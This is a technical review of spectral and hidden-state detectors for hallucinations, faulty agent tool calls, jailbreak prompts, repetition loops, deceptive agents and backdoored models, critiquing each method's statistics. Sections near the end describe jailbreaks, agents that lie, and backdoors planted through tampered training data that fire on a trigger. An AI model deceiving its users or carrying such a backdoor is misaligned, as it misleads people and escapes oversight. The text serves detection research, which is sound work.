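Noël's detector is one of several that use attention without the hidden states. An earlier one is LapEigvals, from *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, EMNLP 2025). It keeps the direction of attention, so its Laplacian is lower triangular (every entry above the diagonal is zero) and the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries. Each eigenvalue is the average attention a token receives minus the attention it gives itself. The "spectrum" is therefore a sorted list of these differences and involves no waves.

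Binkowski and colleagues take up to 100 of the largest values from every head in every layer, compress them to 512 numbers, and train a logistic regression on labels from GPT-4o-mini. With Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.89 across six question-answering datasets. A control that used the eigenvalues of the raw attention matrices scored 0.77 to 0.84. Those eigenvalues are also diagonal entries, each being a token's attention to itself. Including the attention a token receives from later tokens therefore seems to improve detection, and that attention can be computed without spectral theory.

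Khazem goes back to links without a direction in the June 2026 paper on Free-Energy Signatures (FES), and tries to use the full list of eigenvalues. The method borrows its formulas from physics, treating each eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ as the energy level of an imaginary system:

$$Z(\beta) = \sum_k e^{-\beta\lambda_k}, \qquad F(\beta) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(\beta)$$

When $\beta$ is small, all the eigenvalues contribute about equally to $Z$, and when it is large only the smallest ones matter. Evaluating the free energy $F$ at 20 values of $\beta$ therefore describes the list at several levels of detail. Khazem adds an entropy and a heat capacity (a measure of how spread out the energies are) at the same 20 values, plus 30 values of the spectral form factor

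$$g(t) = \frac{1}{N^2}\left|\sum_k e^{-it\hat{\lambda}_k}\right|^2$$

where $\hat{\lambda}_k$ is the eigenvalue after a rescaling that makes the average gap between neighbours equal to 1. This is a Fourier transform, but of the list of eigenvalues, and $t$ has nothing to do with time in the text.

The result is 90 numbers per layer, or 2,880 for a 32-layer model, which go into a logistic regression. An advantage of this format is its fixed length for every text, although a layer has fewer eigenvalues than FES has features when the text is under 90 tokens. FES doesn't use the hidden states either. When Khazem added them in a preliminary test on one model and one dataset, AUROC rose from 0.798 to 0.811, so they contributed little beyond the eigenvalues.

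### Spacing between eigenvalues

Khazem's most unusual claim is about the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues. Let $s_i$ be the gap between eigenvalue $i$ and the next. The spacing ratio is

$$r_i = \frac{\min(s_i, s_{i+1})}{\max(s_i, s_{i+1})}$$

For eigenvalues of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, the gaps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, so dividing the smaller gap by the larger in each neighboring pair gives 0.5 both times. Physicists use the average of these ratios to distinguish two kinds of system. The eigenvalues of a large symmetric matrix of random numbers repel each other, so they are fairly evenly spaced and their ratios average about 0.536. Values scattered independently along a line, a Poisson pattern, often fall close together, and their ratios average about 0.386.

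On HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, the ratio averaged 0.52 for correct answers and 0.41 for hallucinated ones across six models. Khazem concludes that attention in correct answers resembles a well-mixed random matrix, while attention in hallucinated answers splits into weakly connected local pieces.

These averages can't describe typical individual answers. In Khazem's test on synthetic spectra with 64 eigenvalues each, the ratio separated random-matrix patterns from Poisson ones with an AUROC of 0.994. If most correct answers had ratios near 0.52 and most hallucinated ones near 0.41, the ratio should separate them almost as well on texts of that length. But on HaluEval the whole descriptor, trained with labels, reaches an AUROC of only 0.86, so the two groups must overlap much more than their averages suggest. The paper's plus-or-minus values don't show this overlap because they measure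 variation between models, not between answers.

Khazem also builds a label-free score, which measures how far an answer's form factor is from that of a random matrix. Its AUROC averages 0.71 over six models and six datasets. On four question-answering datasets, hallucinated answers are further from the random-matrix pattern. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the two mathematics datasets, the direction reverses and *correct* answers are further away. (An earlier remark in the paper has the mathematics result the other way round, in conflict with the experimental section.)

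Khazem describes the reversal as a property of the task that "a single calibration bit" can fix. Setting that bit requires labelled answers, so the detector isn't fully label-free. If the AUROC were 0.71 on every dataset with the right orientation, using one orientation throughout would change the two mathematics scores to 0.29 and lower the average to 0.57.

The paper also proves a lower bound on this score's AUROC. For large samples, the bound equals the separation between the group averages divided by the score's maximum. In the experiments, the bound is between 0.06 and 0.31, which is below the chance level of 0.5, so it does not guarantee that the score performs better than chance.

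### Singular values in a moving window

The singular spectrum comes from the hidden states themselves and ignores the attention weights. Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025), in *EigenTrack*, follow it as an answer grows. At each token $t$ they join the hidden states from several layers into one long vector $v_t$, then stack the latest $n$ vectors as the rows of a matrix $H_t$. The singular values $\sigma_{t,i}$ of this matrix give the eigenvalues

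$$\lambda_{t,i} = \frac{\sigma_{t,i}^2}{n}$$

The method computes 22 features from each window, including the sum of the five largest eigenvalues, the ratios between successive eigenvalues, the entropy of their shares of the total, and their distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law, which gives the eigenvalues expected from pure noise. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) then reads the features window by window and produces a hallucination score. The GRU is a small neural network that carries a memory from one step to the next. This memory has 16 numbers, according to *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning*.

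Ettori and colleagues expect factual answers to have a few eigenvalues that stand out and hallucinated ones to look more like noise. For noise with variance $s^2$ and vectors of length $D$, the Marchenko–Pastur law places the nonzero eigenvalues between

$$s^2\left(1 - \sqrt{D/n}\right)^2 \quad \text{and} \quad s^2\left(1 + \sqrt{D/n}\right)^2$$

For a 30-token window with 4,096 coordinates per token, the Marchenko-Pastur law puts all 30 eigenvalues of pure noise within about 18% of their average, so a spectrum close to noise is nearly flat. The law also assumes that coordinates average zero. Ettori and colleagues say layer normalization ensures this, but the Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract a mean.

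EigenTrack's plots for a 3-billion-parameter LLaMa model support the expectation only in part. Hallucinated answers had higher entropy and were closer to the noise law, as predicted, but the sum of their five largest eigenvalues and their median eigenvalue were also higher. Both may be higher simply because the hidden-state vectors are longer. EigenTrack doesn't divide the top-five sum by the total, so its classifier can use that extra length.

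For the hallucination tests, the team gave the model a passage with either its real question or an unrelated one written by another model, and a judge model checked the answers. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) describes swapping in unanswerable questions half the time. Either way, the detector might be recognizing that a question doesn't fit its passage.

The second task was out-of-distribution detection, which means flagging inputs unlike those a model normally handles. Here the ordinary inputs were questions from WebQuestions, and the unusual ones were European legal questions from EurLex. The AUROCs with the GRU were:

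| Model | Hallucination, EigenTrack | Hallucination, best competitor | Out-of-distribution, EigenTrack | Out-of-distribution, best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-1B | 0.842 | 0.820 (HaloScope) | 0.855 | 0.832 (energy score) |
| LLaMa-3B | 0.861 | 0.831 (INSIDE) | 0.892 | 0.877 (cosine distance) |
| LLaMa-7B | 0.894 | 0.871 (LapEigvals) | 0.924 | 0.921 (ODIN) |

EigenTrack's out-of-distribution lead shrinks to 0.003 on the largest model, even though it trained on labelled examples from both datasets and its competitors had no such labels. Telling legal questions from everyday ones is also close to topic classification. The highest out-of-distribution score, 0.958 for the vision model LLaVa-7B, may reflect an even easier distinction, because *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* reports that LLaVa's ordinary task was to describe pictures and its unusual task was to answer legal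 questions.

Ettori and colleagues also varied the window length on LLaMa-3B. As the window grew, AUROC fell slowly and the detector ran faster because it had fewer windows to process. They recommend 25 to 50 tokens, and Ettori's later summary uses 30. With a one-token window, the matrix has only one nonzero singular value, the norm of $v_t$, so shortening the window brings the features closer to a record of hidden-state norms. The good results with short windows therefore don't necessarily mean that brief changes in geometry matter.

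### One number per answer

*D-Score*, from the University of Bologna in July 2026, takes the hidden states of a whole text at one layer and counts the singular values that are not much smaller than the largest:

$$D_\tau = \#\left\{i : \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_i} \le \tau\right\}$$

If the singular values are 10, 6, 3 and 1 and $\tau$ is 4, the ratios are 1, 1.67, 3.33 and 10. Three of them are below $\tau$, so the score is 3. A high score counts as a sign of hallucination. The reasoning is that a model processing a false claim may represent both the claim and some evidence against it, and the evidence takes up extra directions. The paper proves that the extra component would raise the score if it were strong enough and perpendicular to everything else.

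Doubling all the hidden states doesn't change the D-Score, so it can't be just a measure of their overall size, as EigenTrack's eigenvalue sum could be. But the D-Score depends on how large the average hidden state is relative to the variation around it, because the method doesn't subtract the average, which probably accounts for much of $\sigma_1$. If the average grew while the variation stayed the same, the score would tend to fall.

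The tests used two datasets of existing texts with human annotations, FAVA-Annotation and the summaries in RAGTruth. The closest competitor, Hidden Score, is another measure based on the singular spectrum. AUROCs are percentages:

| Model | FAVA, D-Score | FAVA, Hidden Score | RAGTruth, D-Score | RAGTruth, Hidden Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 62.9 | 58.4 | 57.3 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.0 | 57.1 | 61.5 | 55.0 |
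| Vicuna-7B | 63.9 | 58.2 | 60.2 | 51.9 |

These scores are modest, and the D-Score values are somewhat optimistic because they come from whichever layer did best. The FAVA percentages are consistent with a test set of 334 texts, half of them hallucinated. On a set that size, an AUROC of 63 has a standard error of about 3 points. The perplexity and entropy baselines each have the same AUROC for Llama-2-7B as for Llama-3-8B, to two decimals. Two different models are very unlikely to match that closely, so at least one set of baselines may have been copied.

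The Bologna team then asked each model directly whether a text was hallucinated and kept only the hallucinated examples that the model recognized. If the score detects a conflict inside the model, it should perform better on these examples. Its performance rose to 72.5 for Llama-3-8B and 65.5 for Vicuna-7B but stayed at 62.8 for Llama-2-7B, so support for the theory comes mostly from one model and 118 texts.

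The score can't exceed the number of tokens, and the team warns that long or varied texts could raise it without any hallucination. They leave results for texts of similar length to future work.

### Which spectra depend on order?

Shuffling the rows of a hidden-state matrix $H$ means multiplying it by a permutation matrix $P$, which has a single 1 in each row and column. Since $P^\top P$ is the identity,

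$$(PH)^\top (PH) = H^\top P^\top P H = H^\top H$$

The singular values of $H$ are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $H^\top H$, so they don't change. For example, three tokens with states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) give

$$H^\top H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

in any order, with singular values √3 and 1. The D-Score is therefore the same for a text's hidden states in their original order, in reverse, or at random.

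The graph measures also don't depend on how the tokens are numbered. If we renumber the tokens but keep the attention links between them, $L$ becomes $PLP^\top$, which has the same eigenvalues, and its eigenvectors are reordered in the same way as the hidden states. HFER, smoothness, the Fiedler value and the FES features therefore stay the same. LapEigvals discards the token positions when it sorts its values.

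These shuffles rearrange numbers that the model has already computed. Shuffling the words before the model processes them would change the hidden states and attention weights, so word order still affects all of these spectra indirectly. But once the model has computed the states, the detectors don't use their order.

EigenTrack is the exception, because each window covers a particular stretch of text and the GRU reads the windows in sequence. Suppose a 30-token window moves through a 128-token answer one token at a time, giving 99 windows. Swapping the states of two neighbouring tokens in the middle of the answer changes only the two windows that contain just one of them. If the windows don't overlap, the GRU gets only four full windows, and a swap inside a window changes nothing. Ettori and colleagues describe an update at every token, although their account of the running time would fit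 non-overlapping windows better.

Layer order doesn't affect EigenTrack's singular values either, because rearranging the layers the same way in every $v_t$ only rearranges the columns of $H_t$. Layers whose hidden states have larger norms dominate the result unless the detector rescales them first.

| Method | Input | Uses token order? | Uses layers how? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph HFER and smoothness | attention and hidden states | no | separate value for each layer |
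| Noël's detector | attention | no | last layer only |
| LapEigvals, FES | attention | no | separate features for each layer |
| EigenTrack | hidden states | only through the windows and the GRU | joined, in any order |
| D-Score | hidden states | no | one chosen layer |

Separate features for each layer let a classifier learn that layer 20 matters more than layer 5, but they don't make it use the order of the layers. A logistic regression would do equally well if the layers were shuffled the same way for every answer.

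Ettori and colleagues credit much of EigenTrack's performance to modelling change over time, but their experiments don't isolate its effect. They compare the GRU with two other recurrent networks that also read the windows in sequence. Comparing it with a classifier that receives the 22 features averaged over all windows, or with a GRU trained on windows in random order, would show how much the sequence adds.

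## Can spectral features flag anomalies other than wrong answers?

Researchers have also tried using spectral features and related measurements to detect bad tool calls, text that degenerates into noise or repetition, and prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A detector can learn to recognize a known kind of failure from labelled examples, or it can learn what normal output looks like and flag any departure from it.

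To flag departures, a researcher can collect a list of features $x$ for many ordinary outputs, compute their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and score each new output by its distance from the mean:

$$s(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

Researchers can set a cutoff using a sample of ordinary outputs, without any examples of failure. They can also choose the false-alarm rate in advance, because a cutoff that 5% of the sample exceeds will flag about 5% of later ordinary outputs, as long as those resemble the sample. But without examples of failure, they can't tell how many failures the cutoff catches. An unusual output may also be harmless, such as a correct answer in Welsh.

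In most published tests, the detector is trained on labelled examples of the anomaly it is meant to detect. Ettori and colleagues, for instance, trained EigenTrack's out-of-distribution detector on labelled examples of the unusual inputs, so they didn't test whether it could detect kinds of input it hadn't been trained on.

### What a false-alarm rate means in use

Suppose one output in 1,000 is bad, and a detector catches 90% of the bad outputs and raises a false alarm on 5% of the good ones. Among 100,000 outputs, 100 are bad, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 good outputs. Only 90 of its 5,085 alarms, or 1.8%, are correct.

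In general, if $b$ is the share of bad outputs, $r$ the recall (the share of bad outputs caught) and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right, called precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

For half of the alarms to be right in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

AUROC doesn't show this problem because it doesn't depend on $b$. If the scores of good and bad outputs follow normal curves of equal width, the detector in the example has an AUROC of 0.98, which is higher than any of HSAD's eight scores.

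### Bad tool calls

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as programs that book appointments or move money. A tool call can have the right format but name a function that doesn't exist or pass a wrong value. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (Noël, 2026) looks for such errors with four measures of the attention graph at each layer: HFER, spectral entropy, the Fiedler value and smoothness (rescaled so that 1 is smooth and 0 is rough).

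Three models each made 1,000 calls, and about a fifth of the calls were wrong. The table shows the single feature with the highest recall for each model, and the best AUROC from any combination of five features. The share of valid calls that were flagged is calculated from the reported counts.

| Model | Single feature | Bad calls caught | Precision | Valid calls flagged | Best AUROC, five features |
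|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | smoothness, layer 26 | 213 of 217 | 23.6% | 88% | 0.845 |
| Mistral 7B | entropy, layer 3 | 196 of 207 | 22.0% | 88% | 0.900 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | smoothness, layer 7 | 156 of 200 | 40.0% | 29% | 0.875 |

On Llama, the detector reaches a recall of 98.2% by flagging about 900 of the 1,000 calls. Noël presents this as near-perfect detection, but flagging every call would give a recall of 100% and a precision of 21.7%, slightly below the reported 23.6%. The feature's AUROC is 0.541. It contains a little information, since only four of the hundred or so unflagged calls are bad.

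Noël also bases the "Loud Liar" phenomenon on this result, claiming that Llama's failures are unusually visible in the spectrum and Mistral's less so. The models do seem to differ, but Llama has the lowest AUROC of the three, which suggests that its failures are the hardest to see. Llama's strongest single feature also has a smaller effect (1.15 standard deviations) than Mistral's (1.29) or Qwen's (1.45).

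The five-feature combinations do detect bad calls, but they are less useful when bad calls are rare. Noël's recommended rule for balanced deployment comes from a test on financial requests, where Llama got 61.3% of its calls wrong. The rule caught 86.1% of the bad calls with a precision of 81.0%, so it also flagged about 32% of the valid ones. If one call in 1,000 were bad, its precision would be about 0.3%. A stricter rule for general requests caught 22 of 217 bad calls and flagged none of the 783 valid ones. Its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, and at that rate most of its alarms would be false if one call in 1,000 were bad.

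Noël's method requires 50 to 100 labelled calls to choose the features, layers, directions and cutoffs, although he describes it as training-free. Four measures at each of 32 layers give about 265 million possible sets of five features, while 100 labelled calls would include only about 22 bad calls. The choices also don't carry over to other models or to very different tools.

The comparison with perplexity is also uneven, because the direction of the spectral rules is set from the calibration data and perplexity's is not. Noël dismisses perplexity as a detector partly because its AUROC on Qwen is about 0.28, but reversing the sign of the score would make that about 0.72. On Mistral, perplexity reached 0.79, compared with 0.80 for smoothness at its best layer.

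### Hidden states as brain recordings

In *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, Ugail and Howard (2026) treat coordinates of the hidden state like the channels of an electroencephalogram (EEG). They had GPT-2-medium, a 24-layer model, write 15 texts of 256 tokens in each of five regimes. At each token they recorded 32 coordinates from each of layers 1, 4, 7 and 10, which gives 128 channels. They subtracted each channel's mean and divided by its standard deviation, so differences in average size can't affect the results.

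One half of Ugail and Howard's composite index, $\Psi'$, measures persistence over time with the Hurst exponent $H$. To estimate $H$, they take a running total of each channel, cut it into windows of 4 to 32 tokens, remove the linear trend from each window, and measure how fast the remaining fluctuation grows with window length. Unrelated values give $H = 0.5$, and persistent ones give a higher $H$. The index rises as $H$ approaches 0.7, a target they take from recordings of people who are awake.

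The other half does use frequencies. A filter keeps oscillations of 0.05 to 0.15 cycles per token, or one cycle every 7 to 20 tokens, and a Hilbert transform gives each channel's phase $\theta_i$ at every token. The alignment of the $C$ channels at token $t$ is

$$R(t) = \left|\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{i\theta_i(t)}\right|$$

which is 1 when all the phases agree. The standard deviation of $R$ over the text, $M$, is called metastability. Ugail and Howard standardize both halves across all 75 texts and average them. The index therefore relies on one fixed frequency band and never looks at the rest of the spectrum.

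| Regime | $H$ | $M$ | $\Psi'$ (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning prompts | 0.721 | 0.041 | 0.41 ± 0.08 |
| Prompts asking for repetition | 0.672 | 0.039 | −0.58 ± 0.10 |
| Reasoning prompts, very high temperature | 0.691 | 0.040 | −0.19 ± 0.06 |
| Reasoning prompts, attention heads removed | 0.722 | 0.039 | 0.17 ± 0.09 |
| Reasoning prompts, noise added to weights | 0.717 | 0.040 | 0.19 ± 0.08 |

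After correction for multiple comparisons, reasoning differed significantly only from the high-temperature regime. The paper reports a t statistic of 2.48 for reasoning versus repetition and treats the difference as not significant, but this is inconsistent with its means and standard errors, which imply a t statistic of about 7.9.

The metastability values are a bigger problem. If 128 channels had unrelated phases, the standard deviation of $R$ would be about $\sqrt{(4-\pi)/(4 \times 128)}$, or 0.041. The values for all five regimes are within 0.002 of that, so the half of the index that uses frequencies may be measuring chance alignment between uncoordinated channels.

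The design also can't separate the effects of the model's internal condition from those of its text. Ugail and Howard damaged only layers 20 to 23, and temperature affects only the choice of the next token. The states in layers 1 to 10 depend on the text so far and on weights that are identical in all five regimes. An undamaged model reading the same texts would have produced the same states in those layers, so every difference in $\Psi'$ comes from the prompts and what the model wrote.

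### Entropy trends in jailbreak prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to break its safety rules. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) presents a jailbreak detector that uses the order of the tokens but no Fourier transform. The detector takes each prompt token's hidden state at an intermediate layer and multiplies it by the model's output matrix, skipping the remaining layers. This shortcut, known as the logit lens, gives a probability for every possible next token. The detector then computes the entropy of those probabilities at each prompt token, and its score describes how the entropy changes along the prompt.

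The simplest score, monotonicity, is the share of steps on which entropy moves in a chosen direction. At about 69% of the way through the model's layers, its AUROC averaged 0.941 on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and 0.759 on Gemma-7b, over six pairings of harmful and harmless datasets. The direction is downward for Llama and Qwen but upward for Gemma, so choosing it requires labelled prompts.

A detector based on Fourier magnitudes would not distinguish a rising sequence from the same values in reverse. For example, (1, 2, 3, 6) and (6, 3, 2, 1) have identical magnitude spectra. The detector would also need the phases to tell them apart.

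However, the signal isn't specific to harm. When Nikolenko and colleagues replaced the harmless prompts with harmless ones that resemble harmful requests, average AUROC fell to 0.35, 0.35 and 0.44, which means the look-alikes tended to score as more suspicious than the harmful prompts. They conclude that entropy trends reflect how a prompt is built, and they present the work as a diagnostic study, not a finished detector. They leave comparisons with perplexity, prompt length and hidden-state probes to future work.

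### Deception and backdoors

Nobody seems to have tested whether a frequency transform of hidden states can detect deception. Recent work uses the hidden states directly. *AgentDecept* (2026) trains three logistic-regression probes on one layer of GLM-4.7-Flash, for falsification, concealment and equivocation, and scores an agent's whole run by its highest-scoring token. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that hidden states can predict a deceptive outcome several model calls before the decision, and that the signal strengthens as the run proceeds. This makes time relevant, but the signal's rise is a gradual trend rather than an oscillation.

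Research on backdoors uses frequency in a different sense. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a model learns from tampered training data and shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (2024), frequency describes how quickly a model's output changes as its input changes. A backdoor maps many different inputs to the same output, so it is low-frequency. *ProtegoFed* (2026) looks for tampered training examples by applying a frequency transform to their gradients, which indicate how each example would change the model's weights. Neither method transforms a sequence of hidden states.

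*Catching Contamination Before Generation* (2025) uses graph measures to look for contaminated material in an agent's context, but its frequencies come from attention links.

*When Models Examine Themselves* (Dadfar, 2026) applies an ordinary Fourier transform along the tokens of unusual output. Dadfar prompts a model for 1,000 numbered observations of its own processing, records the length of the hidden-state vector at each token, and computes the power of the slow oscillations in that length. In Qwen 2.5-32B, this power correlated with how often the model used words such as "mirror" and "expand", but the correlation vanished in descriptive writing. Dadfar reports both total power and power per token, to allow for differences in output length. The study measures correlations within unusual text and doesn't test whether the spectrum could flag such text.

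### Repetition

Repetition is the one failure where we should expect a periodic signal without any theory of how models err. If a text repeats the same $P$ tokens, the model's input vectors repeat exactly. The deeper states also repeat, provided the growing context changes them little from one cycle to the next. For a sequence of $N$ tokens that contains a whole number of cycles,

$$x_{n+P} = x_n \;\Rightarrow\; X_k = 0 \text{ unless } k \text{ is a multiple of } N/P$$

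A 256-token answer that repeats one eight-token phrase throughout would have all its spectral energy at $k$ = 0, 32, 64, 96 and 128 and their mirror images, a pattern that ordinary prose does not produce.

Measurements support the assumption about deeper states. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) compared the hidden states of the same token in successive cycles of a loop. As the loop went on, the cosine similarity between these states approached 1 and the difference in their lengths vanished.

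Loops would also produce misleading scores in some other spectral detectors. Ettori and colleagues expect anomalous behavior to push the singular spectrum toward that of noise, but eight repeating states occupy at most eight directions, whereas noise spreads across many. Under the D-Score, many directions are a sign of hallucination, so a loop would tend to lower the score.

A verbatim loop is just as easy to find in the text. Without access to the model, a program can count how many tokens match the token $P$ places earlier, for every $P$ up to a few hundred. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) identified degenerate text in 6.8% of generations, with repeated phrases averaging 186 characters. Perplexity is a poor substitute for this check. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) found that looping text has surprisingly low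 perplexity, presumably because each cycle makes the next easier to predict. *LZ Penalty* (2025) documents a loop by Gemini 2.5 Pro inside a commercial coding tool, so the problem isn't confined to small models.

Hidden states could be more useful before the wording starts to repeat. Duan and colleagues averaged the final-layer states within each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 clusters. In the loop they plotted, the sentences began to cycle through the same few clusters while their wording still differed.

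Their early-warning system uses a linear probe on each sentence's average hidden state, not the oscillation itself. It adds up the probe scores that exceed a reference level and raises an alarm when the total stays high. Across eight models, it caught 64% to 76% of coming loops, typically 40 or more sentences ahead, with false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal runs. Qwen3-8B fell into such loops on 1.5% of questions from a general benchmark. At that rate, with its detector's 64% recall and 30% false-alarm rate, about 3% of alarms would be correct.

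A Fourier transform of the sentence averages might do better at this stage, but nobody seems to have tried it. It would have to run along sentences instead of tokens, because rephrased sentences vary in length, which would smear the peak in a token-level transform. It would also need several cycles before a peak stood out, which would shorten the warning time. A separate model that turns sentences into vectors might find the same circling from the text alone.

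## Could the scores come from the benchmark rather than the model's state?

A program can find looping text without access to the model, and it may also be able to find many of the answers that benchmarks label as hallucinated. AUROC measures how well a detector's scores match those labels. If an answer's wording, its length or the difficulty of the question also predicts the labels, a classifier trained on hidden states can use those cues, because hidden states encode the text. It can then get a high AUROC without detecting anything that went wrong while the model was writing.

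### When the input contains the answer

Hussain and Kantarcioglu looked for such shortcuts in PARALLAX, their May 2026 comparison of 22 detection methods. They used six labelled datasets and twelve open-weight models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran all 22 methods only on Llama-3.3-70B, and tested four methods on two datasets for the other eleven models.

In four of the datasets (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions), the model reads an input that already contains a correct answer and a hallucinated one, rather than writing its own. If the hallucinated answers tend to differ from the correct ones in length, vocabulary or style, a probe can learn that difference without learning anything about truth.

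To measure the effect, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a score called TXTEMB that uses only text. It represents each answer as a TF-IDF vector, a list of word counts that gives rare words more weight, and takes the cosine similarity of two such vectors:

$$s(r) = \cos\left(\text{tfidf}(r_{\text{hal}}),\ \text{tfidf}(r_{\text{ref}})\right)$$

Here $r$ is the answer under test, $r_{\text{hal}}$ the hallucinated answer and $r_{\text{ref}}$ the reference answer. TXTEMB, which uses no activations, reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

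The published formula can't have produced all of these numbers, so the code must compute something else. The formula's right-hand side doesn't include the answer being tested, so the correct and hallucinated answers to a question get the same score. TruthfulQA pairs 817 correct answers with 817 hallucinated ones, so the AUROC over the whole dataset would be exactly 0.5. The score also needs the reference answer, which nobody has when a model answers a new question. An ordinary classifier trained on the wording of the answers would have been a cleaner control.

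A rerun provides better evidence. DRIFT, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own supervised probe, had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own.

HSAD's scores avoid this flaw because its models write their own answers. BLEURT compares these with the reference answers only afterwards, to assign the labels. The scores could still depend on question difficulty, answer length or the labelling rule.

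### Scores on freely written answers

In the other two datasets, RAGTruth and HaluBench, the input doesn't contain the answer. The table shows AUROCs for some of the methods on Llama-3.3-70B:

| Method | Needs labels? | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | yes | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT | yes | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| HaMI | yes | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
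| Activation variance | yes | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| PRISM | yes | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| HaloScope | no | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| INSIDE | no | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TXTEMB | uses the reference answer | 0.98 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that only SAPLMA and their own DRIFT reliably beat chance on HaluBench, where both averaged an AUROC of 0.88 over the twelve models. But their table shows other methods well above chance too. HaMI, which learns from several sampled answers per question, scored 0.87, and a probe on how much the hidden states vary between samples scored 0.82. Even HaloScope's 0.67 is well above chance, since its standard error is about 0.05 with 100 of the 500 answers used for testing. The table also gives the text control, TXTEMB, 0.77 on HaluBench, while a diagram in the same paper puts it at about 0.50. If 0.77 is right,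 the best probes beat the text control by about 0.11.

The headline finding for RAGTruth is that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but the table again has exceptions, with activation variance at 0.78 and PRISM at 0.39. The benchmark *OpenHalDet* reports scores above that range on the same dataset. SAPLMA scored between 0.70 and 0.78 on four Llama and Qwen models, and MIND reached 0.84 on one of them.

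The two studies probably differ in whether the model wrote the answers being checked. In *OpenHalDet*, each model wrote its own answers and GPT-4o-mini labelled them. PARALLAX used RAGTruth's human annotations, which apply only to the texts that were annotated, so Llama-3.3-70B was probably reading answers that other systems had written. A model's hidden states may contain much less information about another system's mistakes than about its own. The near-chance scores are therefore weak evidence that hidden states contain no signal about unfaithful answers.

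None of the 22 methods applies a Fourier transform. INSIDE and HaloScope are spectral only in the sense that they use eigenvalues or singular values. DRIFT comes closest to treating the layers as a trajectory. It averages the hidden states over the answer at four depths, between 60% and 85% of the way up the stack, and gives a logistic regression the differences between every pair of depths. A version that concatenated the hidden states instead did slightly better on average, scoring 0.72 against 0.67 on TruthfulQA, with both versions at 0.88 on HaluBench. This isn't surprising, because a linear classifier can compute the differences itself.

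The closest method to frequency analysis along the token axis is a classifier that uses statistics of the token log-probabilities, including their variance, which equals the non-DC spectral energy per token. The classifier scored 0.76 on HaluBench, about the same as TXTEMB, and 0.52 on RAGTruth.

### Hard questions

A detector could also score well by recognizing which questions are hard. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly in nine of ten attempts and a hard question in one of ten. A detector that gives every attempt at the hard question the same high score, and every attempt at the easy one the same low score, cannot distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question. But it ranks 81 of the 100 pairs of wrong and right attempts correctly, ties on 18 and gets one backwards. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is 0.90.

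Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates the two sources of such a score:

$$\text{AUROC} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of wrong–right pairs that belong to the same question. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.18 and the within-question AUROC is 0.5. If a dataset has only one answer per question, $\lambda$ is zero and the AUROC reflects nothing but comparisons between questions. The difficulty of the questions could then account for any score, however high.

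Bulut's study matters here for a second reason, which is that it includes Fourier features. It asks whether the first 512 tokens of a mathematical solution predict success. The signal isn't a hidden state but the change in the model's next-token probabilities from one token to the next, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JS}_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(p_t \,\|\, m_t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(p_{t-1} \,\|\, m_t), \qquad m_t = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_t + p_{t-1})$$

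KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. $\text{JS}_t$ is zero when two successive predictions are identical. Bulut centres the sequence on its median, divides by its typical deviation, resamples it to 256 points and tapers the ends. After the FFT, Bulut drops the DC term and rescales the remaining energies to sum to 1. Three numbers summarize the result: the spectral entropy divided by its maximum, the average frequency weighted by energy, and the share of energy at frequencies of 0.10 or less.

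This method avoids several problems of other spectral detectors. The overall size of the fluctuations cancels out, and length doesn't affect the scores because the test leaves out solutions that ended before 512 tokens. But the method uses only one point for every two tokens, so the spectrum can't properly represent patterns that repeat in fewer than four tokens.

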